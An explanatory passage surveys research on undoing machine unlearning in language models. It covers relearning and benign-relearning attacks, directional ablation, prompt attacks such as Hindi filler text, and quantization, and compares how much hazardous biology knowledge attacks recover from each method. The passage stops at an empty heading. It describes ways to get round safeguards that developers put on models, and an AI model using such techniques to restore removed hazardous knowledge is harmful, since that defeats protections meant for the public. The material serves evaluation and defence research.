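# Why some unlearning methods are easier to undo than others

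## What is unlearning, and what counts as undoing it?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained AI model lose part of what it learned without changing the rest. The idea grew out of privacy law. A person may have a right to have their data deleted, but deleting it from a company's database doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since also used unlearning to try to remove copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge, so that a model can still help with school biology but not with growing a pathogen.

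The clean way to make a model unlearn unwanted data is to remove the data and retrain from scratch. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes this as computationally infeasible for large models. Developers instead edit the finished model, but these edits can often be undone. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly "forgotten" knowledge returns under a relearning attack, which is further training meant to restore it.

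Some unlearning methods are much easier to undo than others. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that current unlearning methods are repeatedly undone within dozens of training steps. The toughest defences lasted several hundred steps when outsiders attacked them. Explaining this difference requires a few definitions.

### Weights, activations and training steps

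A language model consists of weights, typically billions of numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. The model processes text by combining it with the weights, layer by layer, and the intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. Activations exist only while the model is processing that text, so any fact the model retains between conversations is stored in the weights. The activations show at most whether the model is using that fact.

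Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers pass information through what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The stream holds one vector for each word or word fragment of the text. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds its result to them, and what it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. In large models each vector can have tens of thousands of entries, and a direction in the stream is a fixed pattern across those entries. Adding a large amount of one pattern can disturb every later layer, but someone who knows the pattern can subtract it.

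Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little more, usually on a small dataset. At each step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how badly the model predicted them (the loss), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model with an unusual loss, and most attacks on these methods then fine-tune it with the ordinary loss.

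### Forgetting on purpose

An unlearning method normally starts from two collections of text. The forget set contains the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set contains text on which the model should stay unchanged. Choosing the retain set is tricky. To remove hazardous biology knowledge from open models, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used research papers as the forget set and Wikipedia articles as the retain set, because biology text too close to the forget set risked reteaching the model what it was supposed to lose. This made the removal less precise, and the models also lost knowledge of introductory virology.

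*SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), defines the ideal result by comparison with a hypothetical model retrained without the forget set. Let p* be the probabilities that the retrained model gives to possible answers, and p_u those of the edited model. The goal is to make the distance D(p_u, p*) as small as possible. This definition concerns only the models' outputs. Two models can give the same answers to every prompt and still differ in their weights, and therefore in how they respond to further training.

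Developers pursue the ideal in at least four ways:

- Some methods scramble the model's internal representations. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, trains the model so that its activations on forget text move towards a fixed random vector, while its activations on retain text stay put.
- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, so that the probability of the forget text goes down. Two common variants limit the damage to everything else: GradDiff adds a retain loss, and Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) uses a loss whose push fades as forgetting proceeds.
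- A developer can also train the model against simulated attacks. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) stages fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that such attacks fail.
- The most drastic methods remove or replace weights. A developer can look for the weights that hold the knowledge and set them to zero, or, as in Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), damage an unlearned model's weights with noise and then repair the model by training it to copy the unlearned model's outputs.

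### Why public weights raise the stakes

Reversal is fairly easy to contain when a company keeps its model on its own servers. Users send prompts and get text back, and even if the company sells fine-tuning as a service, it can apply unlearning as the last step before anyone uses the result. These protections don't work once the weights are public. Casper and colleagues point out that people who download a model can modify it however they like and switch off any filter that came with it, and the developer can't recall the copies. They contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted an update of GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading them over 3 million times a month.

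Li and colleagues wrote that unlearning could remove hazardous knowledge from a model before release, but they acknowledged that their work did not address people who train the knowledge back in afterwards.

### Hidden or removed

An unlearned model that fails every question on a topic may have lost the knowledge (removal) or only stopped producing it (suppression). Ren and colleagues classify methods by which of the two their designers intended, placing gradient ascent under removal and RMU under suppression. However, their survey also discusses findings that many removal methods may work like suppression in practice. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) likewise warns that suppressing a sensitive output does not necessarily remove the knowledge behind it.

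Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the distinction exactly. In their example, two worlds are identical except that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 in one, as it really was, and in 1949 in the other, with training data to match. Someone trains a model in each world and applies the unlearning method to both. The resulting weights would differ somewhat even if the fact were the same, since training involves chance. But the method has removed the fact only if nobody, with any amount of skill or computing power, could do better than a coin flip at telling from the weights which world a model came from.

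In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning method. U removes the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, the answer is worth one bit. A model that has kept the fact intact carries the whole bit in its weights, and a model that has really lost it carries none.

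Chance accuracy doesn't satisfy this demanding standard, because a model can refuse or guess at random while its weights still hold the full bit. Accuracy below chance is worse, because if a model has been trained to reliably answer 1949, anyone who thinks to reverse its answer can recover the fact.

The definition also has limits, most of which Deeb and Roger spell out. It fits only facts that can't be worked out from general knowledge. For example, a model that roughly knows what the WHO is can already rule out that it was founded a million years ago. Their way of testing for unlearning is hard to apply to a skill such as coding, which doesn't split into independent facts. Hiding knowledge well enough may also be sufficient for safety, without removing it. Measuring the mutual information directly would require training a set of large models on alternative histories, which is impractical,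 so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test called retraining on T (RTT). The test retrains a model on some forgotten facts and checks whether other, independent ones return.

### Ways of undoing, and what they cost

Even a model that never knew any biology can learn it from enough biology text. So if an unlearned model regains its biology knowledge after more training, that is weak evidence by itself that the unlearning was undone. The judgment depends on how much training it took and what the training data contained.

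*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists several attacks that work without training and use only prompts, such as rephrasing a question or translating it into another language. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these from model tampering, which it defines as changing the model's weights or activations. In its experiments, tampering took less computation than the leading automated searches for prompts, and fine-tuning generally recovered more. Tampering also can't be prevented once a model's weights are public, so it is the threat to measure.

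The most direct way to tamper with an unlearned model is to retrain it on the forget set or similar text. This works well, but the results are the hardest to interpret because the attack data may contain the answers. Training on related but harmless text, such as general biology, reduces this problem, and training on unrelated text nearly eliminates it. If a model starts answering virology questions again after brief training on miscellaneous Wikipedia articles, it is very unlikely to have learned virology from those articles. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the original performance of models unlearned with RMU or another method, LLMU.

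Someone can also try to undo unlearning without training, by editing a direction in the model's activations. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) computed the average difference at each layer between a model's activations before and after unlearning, then removed that direction while the model was running. This is called directional ablation. If knowledge comes back this way, it must still have been in the weights, since no training took place.

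The resources these attacks need are measured in units that are hard to convert into one another. Steps count how often the attacker updates the weights. Examples count how many distinct pieces of text the attacker needs. An attack with few examples can still take many steps, because a training run can reuse the same ten examples repeatedly. Access to the original model is a different kind of requirement. Łucki and colleagues assume it for their main version of directional ablation. That version is useful for finding out what unlearning did, but it is a slightly odd threat, because an attacker who already has the original hardly needs the unlearned copy. They also built a variant that doesn't require the original.

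Reported figures for the effort needed to undo unlearning also rarely include trial and error. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates (which set the size of each update) and kept the best result, so the full search took several times as much compute as the successful run. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Even if one method takes ten times as many steps to undo as another, someone with a free afternoon and a rented graphics card may still be able to undo it.

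### Measuring what comes back

Much of the evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), published by Li and colleagues. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, 1,273 of them on biology. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Evaluators usually take whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so refusing to answer does not by itself lower a model's score.

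The test uses proxy questions because publishing a test of real weapons knowledge would spread that knowledge. Experts instead wrote questions on topics that lead up to it or border on it, and discarded any they judged sensitive. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge it would need to help with a weapon. A high score is weaker evidence that it could help, because a model may know the individual facts without being able to combine them. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues kept 122 of the discarded biology questions as a private test. Models scored about the same on it as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

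Łucki and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after unlearning with RMU. Its score on the biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Judged by its answers alone, the model was close to what a developer would want.

Models start from different scores and methods push them down by different amounts, so raw accuracy after an attack is a poor basis for comparison. A fairer measure is the share of the gap recovered:

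share of the gap recovered = (accuracy after attack − accuracy after unlearning) ÷ (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after unlearning)

In an invented example, a model scores 70% on a quiz about capital cities, unlearning lowers its score to 30%, and an attack raises it back to 60%. The attack has regained 30 of the 40 lost points, or 75%.

Published figures do not always follow this formula. Deeb and Roger's "recovery rate" divides the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. In the capitals quiz, if the original model stays at 70% and the unlearned model reaches 60%, the recovery rate is 60 ÷ 70, or 86%. An attack that recovered nothing would still score 30 ÷ 70, or 43%. Their headline recovery rate of at least 88%, for facts from the original training, is therefore not a share of the gap, though it is high by either measure.

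The share has its own weakness, which is that measurement errors affect it more when the gap between the two scores is small. If the gap is 40 points, a 2-point error in the accuracy after the attack shifts the share by 5 percentage points. If the gap is 10 points, the same error shifts it by 20. Łucki and colleagues concentrated on the biology questions because unlearning had opened a much smaller gap on the cybersecurity ones, where the results fluctuated.

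## How can a test tell recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge?

Suppose a developer makes a model forget a list of capital cities, and an attacker then trains it on the same list until it answers correctly again. The final score looks the same whether the training recovered old knowledge or taught the capitals from scratch.

### Relearning time

One test measures how quickly the knowledge returns. The 2024 survey *Machine Unlearning* defines relearn time as the number of epochs (passes through the training data) that an unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on the forgotten data. A short relearn time suggests that the model kept much of the knowledge.

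Relearning speed has to be compared with that of a model that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model relearns the capitals in 50 steps and the never-trained model needs 500, most of the knowledge was probably still there. If both need 50, the speed is not evidence of hidden knowledge. The survey describes the Anamnesis Index, which makes this comparison by dividing the unlearned model's relearn time by that of a model retrained without the data. A value near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a much lower one indicates leftover information. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) similarly argues that evaluators should check whether the unlearned model's internal representations changed in the way that retraining without the forget data would have changed them.

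Few studies include a never-trained baseline, because retraining a large language model to get one costs too much. Deeb and Roger consider the missing baseline the main problem with relearning time. They add that some methods deliberately slow fine-tuning, which can lengthen relearning time even when the knowledge is still in the model. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) criticises studies that measure relearning time in seconds, because this reveals little about how the model is learning.

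### Retraining on some facts and testing others

RTT gets around the missing baseline by keeping the attacker away from the facts in the final test. It has five steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that someone who knew all but one of them still couldn't work out the last.
2. Split them at random into two groups, T and V.
3. Apply the unlearning method to both groups.
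4. Retrain the unlearned model on T only.
5. Test it on V.

For example, T might contain the fact that Pac-Man came out in 1980, and V the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. Knowing the first fact doesn't help a model work out the second. If the model can recall the second fact again after retraining on the facts in T, that knowledge must already have been in its weights. The test assumes that unlearning suppressed both groups in a similar way, so that lifting the suppression on T also lifts it on V.

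Deeb and Roger frame this as a contest between a developer, who picks the unlearning method U, and an attacker, who picks the attack A:

U* = argmin_U max_A E[accuracy on V of A_T(U(θ))]

Here θ is the original weights, U is applied to both groups of facts, the subscript in A_T means that the attacker may use T, and E is the average over random splits. The best method, U*, leaves the strongest possible attacker with the lowest accuracy on V. RTT is only one attack, so its score is a lower bound on the strongest attacker's accuracy. High accuracy on V shows that the knowledge was still there, but if accuracy is low, a different attack might still recover it.

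### What Deeb and Roger found

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on four sets of facts. Each set had five parts of 157 questions, with four parts used as T (628 questions) and the fifth as V. They tried three unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU, and training on plain statements of each incorrect answer option. They wrote the facts as ordinary sentences for unlearning but as multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because a method should remove a fact and not just one wording of it. For the main results, they allowed unlearning to lower accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%.

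The original WMDP contains near-duplicates and groups of questions that test one skill with the same template. To make the facts independent, Deeb and Roger filtered it so strictly that only 785 of 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions were left, although keeping most of the others probably wouldn't have caused a problem. For MMLU, they grouped the subjects into ten broad categories, retrained on four and tested on another.

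| Dataset | Facts | When the model learned them | Recovery rate after RTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining (its original training) | At least 88% |
| MMLU | Exam questions from many subjects | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP questions after filtering | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| Random Birthdays | Random names with random birth years | Fine-tuning for the experiment | High for RMU, under 35% for the other two methods |

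A recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned models ended up close to models that had never undergone unlearning, although the rate isn't the share of the gap that was closed.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the facts survived because the unlearning methods were too gentle, since they also had to preserve everything else the model knew. They strengthened RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, no better than guessing. RTT still recovered the dates, so even unlearning strong enough to ruin the model had not removed them.

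Random Birthdays is the exception. If the original model knows nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25%, so a rate under 35% suggests that little hidden knowledge remains. GradDiff and training on wrong answers may really have removed most of these facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make fine-tuned facts easier to erase. They recommend testing unlearning on pretrained facts, because fine-tuned ones can make a method look more robust than it is.

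An earlier version of the dataset gave the opposite result. A few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and RTT recovered the information after unlearning. When a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for GradDiff and training on wrong answers. A small flaw in the independence of the facts had changed the conclusion for two of the three methods.

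Deeb and Roger also ran RTT on a Llama that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. They put the margin of error for RTT scores at up to about 5.5 points, and picking the best result raises the figure further, so training on T taught the model little or nothing about V.

### Reading a low score

An unlearning method could hide facts in a way that RTT can't reverse. For example, a model might learn to withhold each person's birthday separately, so that retraining it on some birthdays wouldn't bring back the others. If it had instead learned a single habit of withholding all birthdays, a little retraining could break that habit.

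To test the harder case, Deeb and Roger built a model whose knowledge they knew was intact. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and ran GradDiff on the second half, with other people's birthdays as the retain set so that the model couldn't succeed by withholding birthdays in general. Its accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays it was supposed to forget and was 82% on the others. RTT quickly raised accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 83%, recovering about three quarters of the lost accuracy.

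RTT succeeded in a case meant to defeat it, which makes a low RTT score better evidence of removal. The experiment also supports the optimistic reading of the Random Birthdays result, that GradDiff erased the birthdays when it could change every layer. They were mostly unrecoverable in that case, but recoverable when GradDiff couldn't change the layers that stored them. A low score still isn't proof of removal. Deeb and Roger expect that RTT could fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, such as a different layer.

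A low score can also come from a broken model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a relearning attack on eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. Some of the others regained little, but only because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Without a check on general ability, these would have looked the most secure.

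Comparisons between methods must also account for the models' different scores after unlearning. Xiao and colleagues, who still used RTT in 2026, did this by saving a copy of the model after every epoch of unlearning, attacking each copy separately, and comparing copies that had almost the same accuracy before the attack.

### When the test itself teaches

RTT depends on T containing no clues about V. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this kind of assumption fails. The paper uses TOFU, a popular set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and Phi-1.5, a small model that came out before TOFU existed and so can't have known anything about the invented authors. After the model was fine-tuned on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions from TOFU, its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly,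 although those questions were about different people.

One likely reason is that invented authors follow patterns. For example, the TOFU author Takashi Nakamura comes from Tokyo, and a model trained on enough such pairs can use a new author's name to guess where that author comes from. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would wrongly conclude that it had retained the answers after unlearning.

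Prompts can add information too. Łucki and colleagues used an automated search to find a string of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) that made an unlearned model answer about 55% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Feng and colleagues calculated that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, enough to hold the correct answers, which amount to roughly 1,430 bits. But the search used fewer than ten questions, so the other answers probably came from the model.

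Their follow-up experiment is more convincing. They trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it had memorised the answers, and used that model to search for a string. When they put the string in front of the questions, the original small Llama, which hadn't memorised the answers, improved from 39.9% to 53.8%. They recommend that evaluators set and report an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add.

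The objection applies most strongly when the training data and test questions come from the same small pool and share patterns, as in multiple-choice TOFU or unfiltered WMDP. It applies much less to attacks that train on unrelated text, and not at all to directional ablation.

RTT has a control for new learning on one of its four datasets, Random Birthdays, where the never-taught model reached only 31.2%. RMU's high recovery rate on that dataset is therefore the cleanest evidence that an unlearning method hid facts without removing them. The other three datasets have no such control, because Llama 3 was pretrained on their facts and no copy exists that wasn't. Some of the recovery on them could be new learning, since a model that trains on hundreds of dated events may get better at guessing dates. But the wrong options are often only a few years from the right one (1971, 1973 and 1978 for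 the king's accession in 1975), so a rough sense of the period doesn't help much and is unlikely to explain a return to nearly the original accuracy.

### Relearning from harmless text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, addressed the confound differently, by training unlearned models on text that was related to the forgotten material but didn't contain the answers. They call this benign relearning.

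In one experiment, researchers taught Phi-1.5 about the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset, then used gradient ascent to make it forget ten of them. They retrained it on questions that mentioned only one book by each author and tested it on the authors' other books. For example, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*, and the retraining questions mentioned only the first. When asked for the second title, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law" before retraining and gave the right title after 30 steps. After 48 steps, it had begun to copy its new training data and answered "Promise by the River Algiers".

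As a control, Hu and colleagues gave the same retraining to a Phi-1.5 that had never learned about the authors, and it produced none of the missing titles. The unlearned model produced 40% of them after 30 steps, which is persuasive evidence that the retraining recovered the titles rather than taught them. Unlike the multiple-choice questions that Feng and colleagues used, this test required exact titles, which are nearly impossible to guess from patterns. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often as gradient ascent continued.

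For hazardous knowledge they couldn't run this control, because the models had learned the material in pretraining. Instead, they had GPT-4 write general background on the topics and filtered out anything that contained an answer. They then asked questions without multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.27 after gradient ascent and rose to 6.2 after benign relearning, close to the level before unlearning.

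They also varied the retraining text and measured multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP. Without retraining, the unlearned model scored 24.7%. Retraining on gibberish left it at 25.1%, while retraining on relevant background in English raised it to 47.8%. The same kind of background in German raised it to 43.8%, even though the two languages share few words.

### Choosing a letter or writing an answer

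How much knowledge seems to return also depends on how evaluators ask for it. Hu and colleagues tested RMU with multiple-choice questions and with written answers. Unlearning lowered the model's multiple-choice accuracy from 51.8% to 30.9%, and benign relearning raised it to 48.1%, recovering 83% of the loss. The rating of its written answers fell from 5.92 to 1.89 and rose only to 2.24, recovering 9% of the loss. Most of those answers repeated a single token over and over.

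This could mean that the attack restored little beyond the ability to pick the right letter, but the fuller knowledge was still in the model. When Hu and colleagues zeroed out the RMU-corrupted layer before retraining, the rating for written answers rose to 4.84, although multiple-choice accuracy was lower, at 40.3%.

Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks tended to restore the original accuracy when they scored a model by the answer letter it gave the highest probability, but recovered much less when they scored it by the full answer text, especially after NPO. Much of the published evidence relies on letter scoring, so it may overstate how useful a restored model would be to an attacker who needs whole explanations.

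### Sentence form and topic

Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works better when the retraining text is more closely related to the forgotten text. *BLUR* (2025), a later benchmark, sorted retraining texts by how close their topics were to the forgotten text and reported that closer ones recovered more. In 2026, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* challenged this explanation. It points out that the benchmark's retraining sets differed in size, so one pass through a larger set gave the model more updates. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so measuring at a fixed point can miss the peak. When runs had equal numbers of steps and were compared at their best results, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, even *lorem ipsum* placeholder text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

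The study proposes that syntactic similarity, meaning how closely sentences match in form, matters more. In its main experiment, researchers used gradient ascent, NPO and a third method to make a Llama model forget ten TOFU authors, then asked it for those authors' full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they came from. The other contained questions about different authors' full names, in the same wording as the test questions.

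In one comparison, retraining on questions about the same authors recovered none of the names, even after 47 steps, while retraining on questions about other authors recovered 20% after 11 steps and 80% after 23. These percentages are rough because there were only about ten names to recover, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. The study also includes a baseline that relearning tests usually lack. A model trained on TOFU without the ten authors never produced any of their names, whichever set of questions it was retrained on.

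The same thing happened with knowledge from pretraining. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter material, the model regained its answers when it was trained on similarly worded questions about other fictional worlds, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?". Training on a description of Harry Potter and his friends had little effect, even though the description fully or partly answered five of the ten test questions.

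This seems to have happened because unlearning mostly suppressed the standard wording of the answers and left the names largely intact. When the researchers gave the unlearned model the opening of the answer ("The full name of the fictitious author ... is"), it supplied the correct name about 90% of the time. They then reworded the forget questions in many different ways. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, the names no longer came back.

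Form can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hu and colleagues' German text looked nothing like the forgotten English articles and still recovered almost as much as the English version. Another experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* copied the sentence structure of a forgotten article about an enzyme and replaced many of its key terms with nonsense. Training on this text restored nearly all the forgotten information, but the text still named the enzyme, so it kept some connection to the topic.

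Deeb and Roger's results also give reason for caution about using rewording to prevent relearning. Their forget set included reworded versions of each fact, all written as plain sentences. They then retrained the model on multiple-choice questions, which looked different, and the pretrained facts still came back. Rewording did stop relearning in TOFU, but there the model had learned the facts through fine-tuning, and results on Random Birthdays suggest that such facts are easier to remove.

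## How cheaply has each kind of unlearning been undone in the same test?

Researchers who introduce an unlearning method usually choose their own model, forget set and attacks, so their results are hard to compare with anyone else's. Che and colleagues kept all three the same. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology, then ran the same eleven attacks on each resulting model.

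### The methods and the attacks

Every method used the same 1,600 biology passages as its forget set and up to 1,600 passages of Wikipedia text as its retain set. Che and colleagues saved eight checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages) from each method's training run and added a TAR model that its inventors had published, for a total of 65 models.

Four of the eight methods scramble the model's internal representations: RMU, RMU+LAT, representation rerouting (RR) and representation noising (RepNoise). RMU+LAT applies RMU while an adversary disturbs the activations. RR turns activations on forget text at right angles to their original direction, and RepNoise makes them resemble random noise. The comparison also includes GradDiff, which uses gradient ascent, and TAR, which trains the model against simulated attacks.

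The remaining two methods don't fit neatly into these groups. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model to write about the topic like someone who knows nothing about it. PullBack & proJect (PB&J) removes directions in the activations that matter a lot for the text to be forgotten and little for other text. None of the eight methods zeroes out the weights that hold the knowledge or rebuilds a damaged model, so this test didn't cover the most drastic kind of unlearning.

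Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. The other six changed the model itself. Two disturbed its activations, one set the least important 15% of its weights to zero, and three fine-tuned it. Che and colleagues ran the fine-tuning attacks in nine settings, training on hazardous biology papers, ordinary biology papers or Wikipedia text, but never on the test questions. They state a limit of 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes four longer runs with 400 examples and 25 or 50 steps.

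For each method, they reported the checkpoint with the best unlearning score:

unlearning score = (biology accuracy lost − general ability lost) ÷ (original biology accuracy − chance)

Half of the general ability measure comes from MT-Bench, which grades longer written answers and so reflects fluency. The other half comes from two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and AGIEval. RR lowered biology accuracy by 44 points and general ability by about 1 point, for a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. TAR lowered biology accuracy by 42 points and general ability by 38 points, for a score of 0.09.

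### What the attacks recovered

The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where random guessing gives 25%. The share of the gap compares accuracy after tampering to the original model's 70%.

| Method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Share of the gap recovered by tampering | Fluency before attack (MT-Bench, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
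| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | – | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% | 0.13 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% | 0.71 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 85% | 0.78 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% | 0.71 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% | 0.12 |

Tampering recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy for seven of the eight methods. The ranking among most of these means little, because with about 1,270 questions, chance alone can easily shift an accuracy figure by a point or two. Tampering recovered almost all of the lost accuracy for both RR (91%) and RepNoise (88%), so RR is not clearly worse.

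RMU regained a clearly smaller share than the other methods, 70%, but that was still a gain of 31 points. Xiao and colleagues found similar gains when they used RTT on RMU models, between 23 and 31 points on three sets of facts. The extra adversary in RMU+LAT didn't help here, as that model regained a larger share than plain RMU.

The fine-tuning attack that used the least compute was a single training step on 64 passages from ordinary biology papers. It raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One small update on harmless text is very unlikely to have taught a model that much hazardous biology. By comparison, the prompt searches that used the most compute ran text through the model between 5,120 and 25,600 times.

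These figures come from a fixed set of attacks, so they measure how much unlearned knowledge the attacks recovered with little compute, not how many steps a full recovery would take. Che and colleagues also tested only one original model, and other models may respond differently.

### Why TAR's result is not a clean win

TAR recovered only 19% of the gap, far less than any other method. The 19% comes from the source's results table, where TAR's worst case is a rise from 28% to 36%, or 8 points. The source's text is slightly inconsistent with the table, because it mentions one fine-tuning attack that gained more than 10 points. A gain of 10 points would make the share about 24%, still the lowest.

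The larger problem is that TAR had damaged the model before anyone attacked it. The model's fluency score had dropped from 0.78 to 0.12, and Che and colleagues report that their TAR models often struggled to write basic sentences. For this reason, they call TAR's resistance to fine-tuning "unremarkable".

Still, poor fluency can't be the whole explanation, because GradDiff damaged its model about as badly. Its fluency score was nearly the same as TAR's (0.13 for GradDiff), and so was its MMLU score (52% for GradDiff and 54% for TAR). Yet tampering brought GradDiff back to 67% and left TAR at 36%. The TAR model could still answer many multiple-choice questions on other subjects, so it hadn't simply lost the ability to pick a letter. Training against simulated attacks seems to have made recovery harder than it was with GradDiff, though few developers would accept the damage to the model. How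 well TAR holds up against longer and more varied attacks is a separate question.

### Prompts and fine-tuning rank the methods differently

RMU ranks much lower against prompt attacks than against tampering. The best prompt attack recovered 18% of RMU's gap, compared with 5% or less for RR, GradDiff, RepNoise and PB&J, but RMU resisted tampering better than all four. ELM did worst against both kinds of attack.

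Across the whole collection of models, those that resisted one kind of prompt attack usually resisted the others too (the correlations were between 0.78 and 0.97), but fine-tuning on biology followed a different pattern. The fine-tuning results also set a fairly cautious upper bound on what prompts could recover, since the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

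A very simple prompt can still work better than an elaborate search. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tried rewording questions, translating them and putting irrelevant text in front of them. A few paragraphs of Hindi filler text raised the score of an ELM version of Zephyr-7B from about 30% to 57.3%, recovering about three quarters of the gap to the original model's 66.5%.

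The same test was run on some of the models Che and colleagues released. Hindi filler raised an ELM model from 32.5% to 54.7%, well above the 38% that the best prompt attack reached on the ELM checkpoint in the table. An RMU model barely changed, from 27.3% to 27.6%, and an RR model stayed at about 32%. TAR rose from 27.1% to 31.0%, while GradDiff fell from 27.4% to 24.8%.

Jang and colleagues conclude that RMU and TAR removed knowledge more robustly than ELM, but the fine-tuning results contradict this for RMU. Jang and colleagues also warn that TAR and GradDiff may have resisted the prompts partly because the models had become less capable. Both models scored lower than the original on a short version of MMLU.

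### The training data also changes the ranking

Even two fine-tuning attacks can rank methods differently. Fan, Wang and colleagues compared twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025). They attacked each model with 100 steps of training on the forget set and, separately, 250 steps on unrelated tasks: school maths problems, film reviews and pairs of sentences.

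Training on the forget set generally reversed unlearning more than training on unrelated data did. GradDiff, NPO and a variant of NPO resisted forget-set training better than RMU and RR did. The order could reverse with unrelated data. On multiple-choice questions, for example, RMU held up better than NPO. A developer worried about deliberate attacks might therefore prefer a different method than a developer worried about customers accidentally reviving the knowledge.

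This is hard to reconcile with Che and colleagues' results, in which GradDiff recovered 93% of its gap and RMU only 70%. The two studies trained their own models with each method and attacked them with different data for different numbers of steps, and neither shows which of these differences matters. Both found that RMU+LAT offers no consistent improvement over RMU, and that TAR's robustness comes with a marked loss of general ability.

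Fan and colleagues also tried quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. It needs no training data, and many people do it just to run a model on a cheaper machine. Rounding the weights to 4 bits recovered nothing on hazardous biology. NPO stayed at 28%, and RMU went from 27% to 26%.

On a test of forgetting the Harry Potter books, the same rounding raised NPO's score on the forgotten material from 2.1 to 30.3, while its score on material it was supposed to keep fell only from 55.3 to 48.8. Rounding damaged the RMU model in general. Its score fell from 24.4 to 8.2 on the forgotten books and from 59.6 to 25.8 on the retained material, so the lower score on the forgotten books is not evidence of better unlearning. NPO can therefore be immune to an attack that takes almost no effort on one forget set and vulnerable to it on another.

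### Several cheap recoveries on the same checkpoints

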